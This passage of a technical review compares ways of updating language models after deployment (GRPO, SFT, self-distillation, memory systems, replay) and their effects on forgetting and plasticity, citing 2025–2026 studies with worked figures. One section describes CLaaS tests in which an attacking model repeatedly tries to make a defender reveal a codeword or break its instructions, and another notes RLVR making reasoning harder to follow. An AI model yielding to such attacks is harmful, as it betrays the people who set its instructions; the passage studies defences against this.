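The form of the training data also matters. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained Qwen3 models on invented facts, then on 20 to 100 more. Training on bare statements mostly taught the models to recite a fact. Training on varied restatements narrowed the gap between reciting a fact and using it from 27.4 to 5.4 points. Berkeley's question-and-answer pairs are much like bare statements, so SFT may have failed there more because of the data than because weights can't hold new facts.

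### Trends buried in noise

For the third setting, the Berkeley researchers asked the model to read a company's annual filing and predict whether its share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. They trained it on about 500 filings a year from 2015 to 2020, in chronological order. After training on each year's filings, they tested it on 50 filings from every year in that range. Each filing is about 10,000 to 13,000 tokens long, and the answer is a single word. The frozen model was right about half the time.

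GRPO lost accuracy on both past and future years. SFT stayed near chance. SDFT stayed around 50% on past years and rose to about 62% on future ones. Cartridges, which leaves the model's weights frozen, stayed at 55–58% on both.

The researchers blame the noisy reward, and GRPO's advantage calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and the model answers "up" in five of eight attempts. If the share price rose, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.484, so each "up" gets an advantage of about 0.77 and each "down" gets −1.29. If the price fell instead, the rewards are swapped. The mean becomes 0.375, the standard deviation stays the same, and the advantages become −0.77 for "up" and 1.29 for "down".

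A wrong label therefore reverses the advantage of every response to the prompt:

(1 − r) − (1 − mean) = −(r − mean)

Here r is the reward a response should have received. If a share e of the labels is wrong, independently of the model's answers, the average advantage is:

(1 − e) · A + e · (−A) = (1 − 2e) · A

With e = 0.45, this is 0.1 · A. Out of 100 filings, 55 push the model the right way and 45 push it the wrong way, so the net effect is the same as ten filings pushing it the right way.

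This can happen even when the stock data is correct. If the best possible reading of a filing predicts the price movement 55% of the time, the other 45% of outcomes will contradict it and act like wrong labels in training. The 45% figure is illustrative, since the researchers didn't measure how predictable the prices were.

The average push shrinks to a tenth of its former size, but each filing still pushes the model as hard as before. In a batch of 32 filings with equal pushes, misleading outcomes would outnumber helpful ones a little under a quarter of the time. The model would need more filings to reduce this risk, because extra responses to the same filing would all share its label.

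Still, the average signal is positive, so noise alone should slow learning rather than reverse it. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) also finds, in a mathematical model of GRPO, that noise mainly affects the speed of learning as long as reward quality stays above zero. It measures reward quality as 1 minus the sum of the rates at which the checker accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones, which is again 1 − 2e if both rates are e. The method for correcting noisy rewards in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) also requires this quantity to be above zero.

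Such results can make RLVR look more tolerant of errors than it is in practice. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes an earlier claim that RLVR still works when 40% of rewards are flipped at random. Real checkers usually follow fixed rules, so they repeat the same mistakes on the same cases. Random flips also partly cancel within a group of eight responses, whereas a wrong label affects all eight. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

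The loss of accuracy in the filings test therefore needs a further explanation. With only 500 filings a year, the model may have learned accidental patterns, or real ones that no longer held the next year. It may also have drifted toward giving the same answer every time.

That last possibility makes the scores hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't report how many share prices rose or fell in each year. A model that always answers "up" would score 62% in a test year when prices rose after 62% of the filings, and 35% in a year when they rose after 35%, without having learned anything from the text. The researchers saw GRPO collapse to the majority answer on this task at a higher learning rate and lowered the rate to prevent it, but a milder bias toward one answer could have remained. Reporting accuracy separately for rises and falls would show whether it did.

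The future-year average also covers fewer years as training goes on. After 2015 it includes five later years, but after 2019 it includes only 2020, with 50 filings. SDFT's best score has a standard error of about 7 points, so it isn't clearly better than guessing, even if rises and falls were equally common.

All three settings use the same 8-billion-parameter model without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers caution that the methods might compare differently on larger models or with reasoning switched on. A larger model might, for example, already give the new version of a fact in some of its samples, so GRPO would have more correct samples to reinforce.

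### Learning from one attempt at a time

The model's actions don't change its later inputs in any of these settings. The researchers tested that situation separately, with chains of web tasks such as creating an email label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. SFT on a larger model's successful attempts raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from zero to 40%. The researchers didn't try GRPO on these chains.

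GRPO is awkward to use live because it needs several responses to the same situation, and an agent that has sent an email can't go back and try a different one. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that learns from a single attempt per situation. The system stores recent attempts and keeps training on them in the background, then loads the new weights into the live model. The updates go into a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to Qwen3-8B.

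They tested it in 100 scenarios, each of which gave a model instructions, such as never revealing a codeword or always writing formal English, while an attacking model tried to make it violate them. The attacker had up to three tries and learned from feedback, so the attacks changed as the defender improved. The frozen defender succeeded 54.3% of the time against one try and 27.2% against three. The researchers split the scenarios into five groups of 20 and tested the model on all five after training on each.

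The comparison included a frozen model with a log of earlier attacks and feedback in its prompt, as well as three reinforcement-learning methods. REINFORCE++ doesn't use the second network that PPO needs, and SDPO here means self-distillation with written feedback. The figures are percentages averaged over nine runs:

| Method | Success on groups not yet seen | Forgetting of earlier groups | Final success on all groups |
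|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | – | – | 27.2 |
| Frozen model with a log | 28.3 | 8.9 | 24.1 |
| PPO | 37.6 | 5.4 | 49.0 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 8.3 | 43.9 |
| SDPO | 61.2 | 4.2 | 75.2 |

The final column favours the updated models, since by then they have trained on every group. The scores on unseen groups are a better test of whether they can handle new attacks. These scores don't subtract the frozen model's accuracy, but SDPO's 61.2% is still far above the frozen model's overall 27.2%. This is the clearest evidence for weight updates among these studies, and it comes from a setting where the inputs actually changed in response to the model.

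SDPO's lead over PPO and REINFORCE++ comes from its feedback as well as its algorithm. After a failure, the model trained with SDPO received written feedback stating that the message had been an attack and that the model's instructions took priority. The models trained with PPO and REINFORCE++ received only a pass or a fail.

The log was also a simple form of memory. It stored raw feedback records, dropping the oldest once it reached 20,000 tokens, and did not condense them into general rules. A better memory might have narrowed the gap, but Fallah and colleagues offer a reason why it might not have. An attacker needs to find only one rule it can break, while the defender has to follow all of them, and each new scenario combines the rules differently.

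Reusing old attempts raised REINFORCE++'s final score from 31.2%, when each attempt was available for only one update, to 43.9%, when it was available for 25. Allowing 50 updates made training collapse because the stored responses came from a model too different from the current one. SDPO, however, did best at 50. Developers with little live data therefore have a reason to reuse it, but the safe amount depends on the method.

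The study tested one small model on one kind of task. Its forgetting score covers only earlier attack scenarios, so it doesn't measure whether the model got worse at ordinary work such as maths or coding.

### Frozen weights with a better memory

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem tested a more elaborate memory system made by their employer, The Memory Company. They had agents attempt 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank, four times each. A program checked whether the bank's database ended up in the right state.

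Every agent could search about 700 policy documents, so the baseline was a frozen model with a good deal of help. In one version, the agent also learned after each conversation whether it had succeeded, and wrote a lesson for its memory. In another, a failed attempt was followed by the verified sequence of correct actions, which the agent turned into a rule of the form "when this happens, do that". Average success over the four attempts was:

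| Model | Document search only | Memory from pass/fail verdicts | Memory from corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | not tested | 39.7% |

Corrections added 10.6 points for Mistral Large (95% interval 5.7 to 15.7) and 14.9 points for Sonnet 5 (95% interval 8.8 to 21.1). These intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of tasks but not for variation between runs, since each condition ran only once. Mistral Large also solved 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory.

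Almost all of the improvement came from repeating the same tasks. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks on the first attempt and 23 on the fourth, and Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 48. First attempts were not clearly better than the baseline, even though the memory already held lessons from most of the other tasks by late in the first round. So there was little sign that experience with one task helped with another.

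The researchers argue that the memory did more than store answers, because the simulated customer varied from one conversation to the next and the agent had to recognize when a rule applied. The models could also use each other's memories. Mistral Large reached 28.9% with the memory built by Sonnet 5, and Sonnet 5 reached 31.4% with Mistral Large's. But both models faced the same 97 tasks, so the rules remain untested on new kinds of request.

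Adding a memory can also make a model fail tasks it previously solved. After solving a task, Mistral Large solved it again on the next attempt 88% of the time with lessons from verdicts, but only 65% of the time with rules from corrections. One possible cause is that the model applies a rule to a similar-looking case where the rule doesn't fit.

The bank's policies stayed fixed during the test, and the feedback was always correct. The study therefore supports using memory for recurring problems, but doesn't show how well memory would handle a changed policy or a wrong correction. It also included no agent with updated weights, so its results can't be compared directly with those of CLaaS.

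Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, combine a memory with part of the machinery of reinforcement learning. Their system, JitRL, stores past situations, the actions taken and the rewards that followed. When a similar situation comes up, it estimates the advantage A of each possible action from those records and adjusts the frozen model's probabilities:

new probability of an action ∝ old probability × exp(β · A)

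The number β sets the strength of the adjustment. If two actions start out equally likely, with advantages of 0.5 and −0.5, then β = 2 raises the probability of the better one to about 88%. This formula exactly maximizes the expected advantage with a KL penalty for moving away from the frozen model. The adjustment applies to the current decision and leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't overwrite other skills, but it depends on finding past situations that are similar enough.

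WebArena is a set of tasks on realistic websites, which each agent attempted five times. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 35.6% of the time without memory, 41.4% with its context filled with records of past attempts, and about 47% with JitRL. Li and colleagues also report that JitRL scored higher than WebRL, which updates a model's weights, at less than a thirtieth of the cost. But they ran WebRL with a different base model, Llama 3.1 70B, so the difference in scores could come from the models rather than from using memory instead of weight updates.

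## Distance from the starting model and the loss of earlier abilities

An update that teaches a model something new can also change answers it already got right. Reinforcement learning seems to cause less of this damage than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the leading explanation is that training a model on its own answers keeps it close to the starting model. Most studies focus on the comparison with SFT, but a model can forget less than it would under SFT and still end up worse than the frozen model.

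### Reweighting answers the model already gives

Suppose a model correctly proves a theorem half the time, and the theorem has several correct proofs. One of these proofs is unusual, and the model writes it with probability 0.02. Training could make the model right at least 99% of the time by scaling up the probabilities of all the correct proofs together, or by making it write the unusual proof almost every time.

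| | Unusual proof | Other correct proofs | Wrong answers | KL(start ‖ new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2% | 48% | 50% | 0 |
| All correct proofs scaled up | 3.96% | 95.04% | 1% | 1.61 |
| Unusual proof at 99%, the rest in proportion | 99% | 0.49% | 0.51% | 4.42 |

The last column gives the KL divergence from the starting model in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms:

scaling up all correct proofs: 0.5 · ln(0.5 ÷ 0.99) + 0.5 · ln(0.5 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 1.61

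favouring the unusual proof: 0.02 · ln(0.02 ÷ 0.99) + 0.98 · ln(0.98 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 4.42

On-policy training tends to keep a model closer to where it started. Suppose a model answers a problem 1,000 times, about 500 of the answers are correct, and 20 of the correct ones use an unusual proof. If the model is then trained only on its correct answers, the unusual proof makes up 4% of the training set, the same as its share of correct answers before training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers from a teacher that always uses the unusual proof would instead push the model toward using it every time, which is a much larger change.

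Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only the current model's correct samples gives the always-correct distribution closest to that model, as measured by KL(new ‖ current). If the current model is right with probability ρ, this minimum distance is −ln ρ, so it is larger for tasks the model rarely gets right. It is 0.69 nats for a model that is right half the time and 6.9 nats for one that is right once in a thousand attempts.

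They also prove that policy-gradient training, which repeatedly resamples and reweights outputs, ends at the always-correct policy closest to the starting one. The proof assumes that the set of possible policies has a convenient geometric shape, which neural networks don't generally have, as they acknowledge. The result therefore suggests that real models will tend toward that policy, but experiments are needed to show how strongly.

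### The comparison with supervised fine-tuning

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on maths, chemistry questions and software tool use. They checked six older abilities, including common sense, general knowledge, following instructions and programming. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can and checked whether it could still open and close drawers. The language models trained with GRPO received a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

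How much a model learns and forgets depends on the training settings as well as the method, so comparing one run of each method would prove little. The researchers trained dozens of models per method and drew each method's Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beat on the new task without losing more on the old ones. As performance on the new task improved, scores on the old tasks stayed nearly level along the GRPO frontier but fell along the SFT frontier, most sharply in maths, where even small gains came with large losses.

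A frontier shows the best trade-off that a wide search can find, but someone who updates a live model every day can't try dozens of settings each time and test every older ability before choosing. The researchers also drew each curve through models within 2 accuracy points of the frontier, so a real loss of about a point would be hard to see.

The damage from SFT went beyond answer format. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, the internal representations of the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94 for similarity to the starting model's, while those of the SFT model scored 0.56. Using a larger model for SFT didn't help, since models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all lost older abilities as they approached high accuracy in chemistry. However, Harmon and colleagues found less forgetting in larger models after instruction tuning when they compared released models with their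 starting checkpoints.

### How well distance predicts forgetting

To test whether distance explains the difference, Shenfeld and colleagues needed far more runs than would be practical with a language model, so they used a small network. The network is given a picture of a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity. For example, "2" is a correct answer to a picture of an 8, so many different ways of answering are equally good. They first trained the network on digits and pictures of clothing together, then on digits alone, and measured how much worse it had become on the clothing pictures.

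The researchers plotted forgetting against KL(start ‖ new), measured only on the new task, for about 500 trained networks and intermediate checkpoints per method. The points fell on nearly the same curve, and a quadratic fit had an R² of 0.96. KL(new ‖ start) gave an R² of 0.93. Measures of how far the weights had moved predicted forgetting much less well, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58.

This would be very useful if it held generally, because a developer can measure KL on the new task without keeping any old data. In the language models, though, R² fell to 0.71. The paper attributes the unexplained variance to measurement noise because the errors around the curve average zero. But the errors of a least-squares quadratic fit with a constant term always average zero, so this isn't evidence that the other 29% is noise.

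Shenfeld and colleagues ran a more direct test on the digit network. They worked out the ideal SFT labels, which are always correct and otherwise follow the starting network's probabilities. SFT on these labels kept more of the old skill than reinforcement learning did. In that setting, the choice of training answers mattered more than whether the algorithm was reinforcement learning. They didn't run this test on a language model, where nobody can list all the correct answers and their probabilities.

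### Change against the frozen model

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful figures for comparison with a frozen model. They started from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 assistants with 1 to 8 billion parameters and trained each on following detailed instructions, on general-knowledge questions, or on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. After each run, they tested the model on the tasks it hadn't trained on, on competition maths, and on two sets of safety prompts. They report the average change from the frozen starting model across these tests. For SFT, they used answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

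| Starting model | Trained on | GRPO: trained task | GRPO: other tasks | SFT: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instructions | +18.4 | −3.4 | −27.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledge | +14.6 | +0.2 | −38.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | +60.4 | +0.5 | −36.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instructions | +17.0 | −0.2 | −5.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Knowledge | +8.4 | −0.2 | −14.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | +29.2 | +0.3 | −29.2 |

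GRPO does slightly worse than the frozen model on other tasks. Counting two smaller models, it lowered the average score on these tasks in 8 of 12 cases, with a mean loss of about 0.5 points across all 12. The two largest losses, 3.4 and 1.6 points, were in Llama models trained on instructions. Most of the other changes are small enough to be noise.

An additional test of open-ended conversation gave similar results. The frozen Qwen 7B model beat GPT-4's answers 36.5% of the time. Its win rate was slightly lower after GRPO on each of the three tasks, at 35.2%, 36.0% and 34.6%. Llama's win rate was 41.6% before GRPO and 43.1%, 41.2% and 42.0% after it. SFT on Countdown almost eliminated both models' ability to hold a conversation, reducing their win rates to 0.0% and 0.4%.

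These averages can hide losses on particular questions. The training also covered one task at a time, in two passes over 10,000 to 13,000 examples, whereas a model under continued training goes through many such updates, and small losses can add up. In the Berkeley study's sequence of three domains, GRPO finished below the frozen model on at least one task, though perhaps only slightly.

Results from released models are more mixed. Harmon and colleagues tested nearly 30 combinations of model and training on about 100 subject areas. They pooled reinforcement learning with SFT on worked reasoning because the two showed similar patterns of forgetting. When this training started from a raw pretrained model, maths and logic improved a lot and forgetting was generally low, but it was moderate for general knowledge and large for culture. A developer who looked only at an overall average could easily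 miss the cultural losses.

That result doesn't contradict the controlled experiments, because the released models also differ in their data, length of training and starting checkpoints. Several of them learned reasoning by imitating a stronger model, so their loss of earlier abilities is weak evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning alone. The result does show that the large gap between SFT and GRPO in small experiments need not appear in carefully built products.

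### The dispute over the cause

Chen and colleagues agree that on-policy data protects old abilities but doubt that distance from the starting model fully explains why. They measured KL(start ‖ new) for their two smallest models and found that it had a correlation of 0.52 with the loss on other tasks, and that more distance did not always mean more forgetting.

The correlation of 0.52 understates the relationship because it pools three tasks with very different KL values. KL ranges from 35 to 1,255 on Countdown and from 0.4 to 48 on general knowledge. Recalculated separately for each task from the published numbers, the correlation is about 0.75 for instructions and 0.90 for both knowledge and Countdown. These estimates are rough because each task has only six results, but the two papers' results are closer than the overall correlations of 0.96 and 0.52 make them appear.

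Most of that correlation comes from the difference between GRPO, which had small distances and small losses, and SFT, which had large ones. Distance is a poor predictor of which kind of SFT causes more forgetting. Chen and colleagues tried SFT on the 70-billion-parameter model's answers and on correct answers sampled once from the starting model, which they call Self-SFT. In four of six comparisons, the version that moved the model further from its starting point caused less forgetting. After training on general knowledge, for example, the small Qwen model lost 14.0 points with Self-SFT at a KL of 3.0, and 11.9 points with the larger model's answers at a KL of 9.2.

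The Self-SFT result doesn't fit the theory well. Correct answers sampled from the starting model are nearly the same as the ideal data that outperformed reinforcement learning in the digit experiment, but training language models on them caused severe forgetting. This is probably because the model saw at most five fixed answers per question, twice, and learned the peculiarities of that sample. Reducing the learning rate by a factor of ten lessened the forgetting, but the model then learned the new task less well, even with more passes.

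Generating new answers from the current model at the start of every pass made a large difference. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, SFT with these answers matched or beat the accuracy of the version trained on the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. This suggests that the answers need to come from a recent version of the model. It also means a developer may get most of the benefit without sampling new answers at every step, which is the compute-intensive part of reinforcement learning.

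In 2025, Lai and colleagues offered a different explanation for why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues describe the explanation as being that the model learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. Chen and colleagues describe it as an implicit restraint that comes from a particular way of calculating the advantage.

Both groups tested the idea by removing the suspected cause. In Shenfeld and colleagues' chemistry experiment, 1–0 Reinforce, which samples from the current model and ignores wrong answers, preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. SimPO, which penalizes wrong answers but uses examples that don't come from the current model, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Chen and colleagues replaced GRPO with plain REINFORCE, which uses the raw reward of 1 or 0 in place of an advantage. Models trained with REINFORCE learned less than those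 trained with GRPO, but after training on knowledge tasks or Countdown, the larger models did no worse on other tasks than before.

Training on instructions was an exception. REINFORCE lost 7.7 points with Llama 8B and 2.9 with Qwen 7B, compared with 3.4 and 0.2 for GRPO, even though REINFORCE learned less in both cases. The advantage calculation may therefore give some protection on certain tasks. Fresh on-policy data still looks like the main cause of reduced forgetting, since REINFORCE forgot much less than SFT everywhere. It is still unclear whether this data works by limiting KL or through something that usually accompanies a low KL.

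### When the starting model can't already do the task

Reinforcement learning can stay close to the starting model only if a good solution exists nearby. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which the model is a probability curve with two humps, one for old knowledge and one that has to move to a new target. When the model was trained to imitate the target, probability spread into the gap between the humps and overlap with the old knowledge fell by 0.12. Reinforcement learning moved the new hump to the target and left the old one almost intact. With a more distant target, reinforcement learning also caused forgetting. When the model had only one hump, it had to give up the old position to reach the new one, and reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than imitation (0.70 against 0.64).

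Language models show something comparable in the text they write while reasoning. RLVR rewards only the final answer, so reasoning in a private shorthand can earn the same reward as reasoning in clear English. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, tested when the reasoning becomes harder to follow. They trained three small pretrained models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using either a variant of GRPO or SFT on the worked solutions, with five runs for each combination of model and method.

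The first step was to find out which models could already do the maths. The untrained models tended to answer the question and then generate new questions, so scoring only the last answer underestimated their ability. Scoring that also counted correct first answers showed that Qwen could already solve most of the problems, while the other two models could solve hardly any.

To measure clarity, the researchers gave other small models part of the reasoning, without the question, and had them guess the final answer. The last column below summarizes how much easier the RLVR model's answers were to guess than the SFT model's. A negative number means RLVR made the reasoning harder to follow.

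| Model | Correct before training | After RLVR | After SFT | Clarity of RLVR relative to SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |

Under RLVR, Qwen mostly had to learn to stop after its first answer, and its reasoning stayed as clear as under SFT. Llama and Gemma had to learn how to solve the problems, and their reasoning became harder to follow. One Llama model, for instance, confused the cost of grooming a dog with the cost of the dog. The pattern held among checkpoints with similar accuracy. Runs of Llama or Gemma that differed only in their random seed also had more trouble following each other's reasoning after RLVR than after SFT, which suggests that each run drifted in a different direction.

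This is a warning about new kinds of input, because those are where a deployed model is most likely to lack the skill. The evidence is limited to one dataset and three models, and the study compares RLVR with SFT, not with the untrained model. SFT trained the models to imitate clear worked solutions, so part of the gap may come from SFT making the reasoning clearer. The study also didn't test whether the models lost older abilities.

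Sullivan and Koller draw the stronger conclusion that keeping reasoning readable will reduce performance. They base this on a proof that any fixed limit on drift from human language also limits the reward a model can earn. The proof's consequences are weaker than they sound, because it measures drift with a KL divergence that covers the final answer as well as the reasoning. In the proofs example, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.99% increases KL(start ‖ new) from 1.61 to 3.91 nats, even though the model writes the same correct proofs in the same proportions. The divergence grows without limit as wrong answers disappear, so a model could exceed any limit on drift just by becoming more reliable, with no change in how clearly it writes. Sullivan and Koller accept that the answers alone can produce the divergence, but they still count that as drift.

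Rewarding readable language has had mixed results. DeepSeek's R1-Zero model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and Sullivan and Koller note that penalizing this improved readability but lowered performance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* cites an experiment on a small model in which rewarding accuracy alone reduced language consistency to zero. In that experiment, adding a reward for staying in the right language fixed the problem without lowering accuracy.

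### Penalties for moving away

A KL penalty of strength β makes training maximize reward − β · KL(new ‖ start). With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the best policy under this objective has a simple form:

new odds of a correct answer = old odds × e^(1/β)

The model in the proof example starts with even odds of being correct. A β of about 0.22 would multiply those odds by 99, raising accuracy to 99% and the probability of each correct proof in proportion. Developers normally use a much smaller β. Chen and colleagues used 0.05 in their experiments, which multiplies the odds by about 485 million, so the penalty hardly restrains a model that is already right some of the time.

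Real training stops long before it reaches this ideal policy, but the calculation fits what Chen and colleagues found. GRPO had a similar balance of learning and forgetting with β at 0.05 and with no penalty, except in the Llama models trained on instructions. Shenfeld and colleagues' language models also kept their older abilities without any penalty. Keeping old skills in these short experiments therefore did not depend on a penalty of the usual size. The penalty may matter more in long runs, where small changes that don't affect the reward have time to build up.

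The formula also shows how the penalty preserves other preferences. *PivotRL* (2026), a paper on a training method developed at NVIDIA and UC Berkeley, proves that the ideal policy leaves the relative probabilities among correct actions unchanged, and also those among incorrect actions. The paper offers this as a reason that abilities unrelated to the training task survive.

PivotRL is meant for agents that take many steps, where having the model repeatedly attempt whole tasks takes a lot of compute. It starts from recordings of an expert agent. A frozen copy of the model tries each recorded turn several times, and the method keeps only the turns where the copy succeeds on some tries and fails on others. GRPO would learn nothing from the other turns, which made up 71% of a random sample of turns. Training then samples new actions at the remaining turns and rewards any action that would work.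 Rewarding only exact copies of the expert's action did no better than SFT.

The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in four areas separately and compared it with the starting model and with SFT on the same recordings:

| Test | Starting model | SFT | PivotRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service with tools | 44.35 | 58.44 | 63.81 |
| Fixing real software bugs | 19.07 | 37.40 | 32.67 |
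| Working in a command line | 5.42 | 13.75 | 20.00 |
| Searching the web | 2.50 | 1.50 | 11.30 |

On maths, science and competitive programming, which were outside the training, PivotRL raised the starting model's average score by 0.21 points, while SFT lowered it by 9.48. (The paper's abstract gives the difference as 10.04 points, but these figures imply 9.69.) This is the best evidence here that a larger model can learn substantial new skills by reinforcement learning and still match its frozen version on other tasks. NVIDIA has also used PivotRL, together with SFT and ordinary reinforcement learning, to train its 120-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Super.

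SFT still did nearly 5 points better at fixing software bugs, so a developer who only needs a coding agent might reasonably accept the forgetting. Each PivotRL model was trained on only one area, so the results don't show what happens when the same model is trained on all four in turn.

### Replaying old material

On-policy training and a KL penalty both use the new task's prompts, so they protect other abilities only indirectly. Replay protects those abilities directly by mixing old material into the training. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) adds a second term to the training loss that penalizes the model for changing its predictions on text that represents what it knew before.

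Developers of open models rarely publish the original training data, but a language model can generate its own text to use instead. Given only the marker that opens a document, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct produces passages that look like its pretraining data, such as the start of a medical abstract, an essay on Cinderella or a piece of Python code.

The researchers taught a 2-million-parameter model to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and do modular addition, one after another. With ordinary training, the model lost each earlier skill. When it also practised on examples generated by its previous version, it kept all of them. The researchers then trained the Llama model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and tracked its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. Penalizing changes on replayed text removed almost all of the forgetting,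 whether the text came from Llama itself or from another model's public training data.

Replaying the other model's data by simply training Llama to predict it made forgetting worse than no replay, probably because Llama had to learn that data too. The penalty on changed predictions avoids this because it only keeps Llama's predictions close to those of the starting model. It adds some computation, but the default replay batch was a quarter the size of the main one. Replay also allowed higher learning rates, which would normally cause more forgetting, so training took fewer steps.

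Replay can't help much if the model has no room for new information. Marek and colleagues pretrained a 6-million-parameter model on 17,000 tokens per parameter, enough to use up nearly all its capacity, and then taught it Spanish. The model could learn more Spanish only by getting worse at English, however strong the penalty. When pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter, the same model improved at Spanish without losing English. Developers now train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run, so a small deployed model may have less room for updates than a large one.

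All of these replay experiments used SFT, and all but the Llama test used models with at most 205 million parameters. There's no obvious obstacle to adding the same term to reinforcement learning, but it would probably help less, because reinforcement learning causes less forgetting.

Replay also depends on the old answers still being right, which is a reasonable assumption when new kinds of task are added and the earlier ones stay the same. When facts change, text written by last year's checkpoint contains last year's facts, and penalizing any departure from it works against the update. A developer of a tax assistant would have to find and remove the passages about the old rates before replaying the rest.

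## Losing the ability to learn the next task

Plasticity is a model's ability to learn from further training. A model that has forgotten an old task can relearn it if it still has plasticity, but a model that has lost plasticity can neither relearn the old task nor learn the next one. This loss matters most when inputs keep changing. Developers accept the side effects of updating a model because updates let it keep up with those changes, but a model that no longer learns still has the side effects and can't keep up.

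In the accuracy matrix, plasticity loss appears as a smaller gain while the model trains on the current stage. Neither backward nor forward transfer includes this gain. To measure the loss, researchers need to train a copy of the starting model on the new task alone, for the same length of time. If the copy and the updated model both start at 20%, and the copy reaches 40% while the updated model reaches 25%, the earlier updates have reduced the gain by 15 percentage points.

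In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on thousands of two-class tasks, one after another. Accuracy fell from as high as 88% on early tasks to roughly that of a linear model by the 2,000th. A simulated walking robot trained with PPO also became worse at adapting as the floor's friction kept changing.

Small language models can also lose plasticity as they keep learning to predict text. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found this loss in models with 5 to 314 million parameters. It began later in larger models, but the delay grew more slowly than model size. These results don't show whether a few hundred reinforcement-learning updates would cause a meaningful loss of plasticity in a model with billions of parameters.

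### When every attempt fails

GRPO learns only from differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. If each response succeeds with probability p and a group has G responses, the chance that the group teaches nothing is:

chance of identical rewards = (1 − p)^G + p^G

With eight samples per group, more than half of the groups are wasted once the success rate falls below about 8.3%. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) derives a threshold of this kind and reports that 85% of groups were wasted at the worst point of training.

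An average success rate can hide the problem. A model that solves every prompt 20% of the time wastes 17% of its groups, while one that always solves a fifth of the prompts and never solves the rest has the same average but wastes all of them. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports a run in which every response failed in 54.75% of groups and every response succeeded in another 14.5%. Loss and accuracy curves can look stable while this happens (*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, 2026), so a developer has to log the share of groups whose responses all succeed or all fail.

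Earlier training could make such failures more common by making the model's outputs less varied. Variety is usually measured by entropy, −sum of p · log p over the possible outputs. Suppose a model would initially try five methods equally often on a new kind of question, and only one works. If training on an earlier task makes it use one method 99% of the time and each of the others 0.25% of the time, entropy drops from 1.61 to 0.07 nats. If the favoured method is a wrong one, only 2% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. With 32 prompts per batch, that is about two useful groups in every three batches, so learning is very slow but not impossible.

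If the favoured method is the right one, entropy is just as low but the model succeeds 99% of the time, so low entropy doesn't show that a model is stuck. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore uses pass@K, which measures whether at least one of K samples is correct.

### Whether this is the cause

The studies make this route plausible, but they don't show that it stops updated models from learning. The best-supported step is that a model with no successes learns nothing. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model puzzles about finding a path through a network with 25 branches. Before training, it failed all 16 attempts at each of 50 puzzles. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, its reward stayed near zero for about 250 steps before beginning to rise. But the researchers hadn't trained this model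 on another task first, so the puzzles were too hard for it from the start.

In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on maths and chat in turn, trying both orders. When reinforcement learning on maths came first, the model finished chat training 9.6 points below a copy trained only on chat. When chat came first, it finished maths training 1.3 points below a copy trained only on maths. Entropy on chat prompts was lower after maths training, and the researchers attribute the larger gap to this.

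Their explanation may be right, but it can't depend much on identical rewards, because a reward model scored the chat responses on a continuous scale and eight responses would rarely tie. Low entropy could still slow learning by giving the model fewer different responses to compare. The researchers didn't test whether raising entropy would restore plasticity.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and relative performance. The correlation fits the explanation too, but a weaker model also fails more problems, so the failures could be either a cause or an effect of poor performance.

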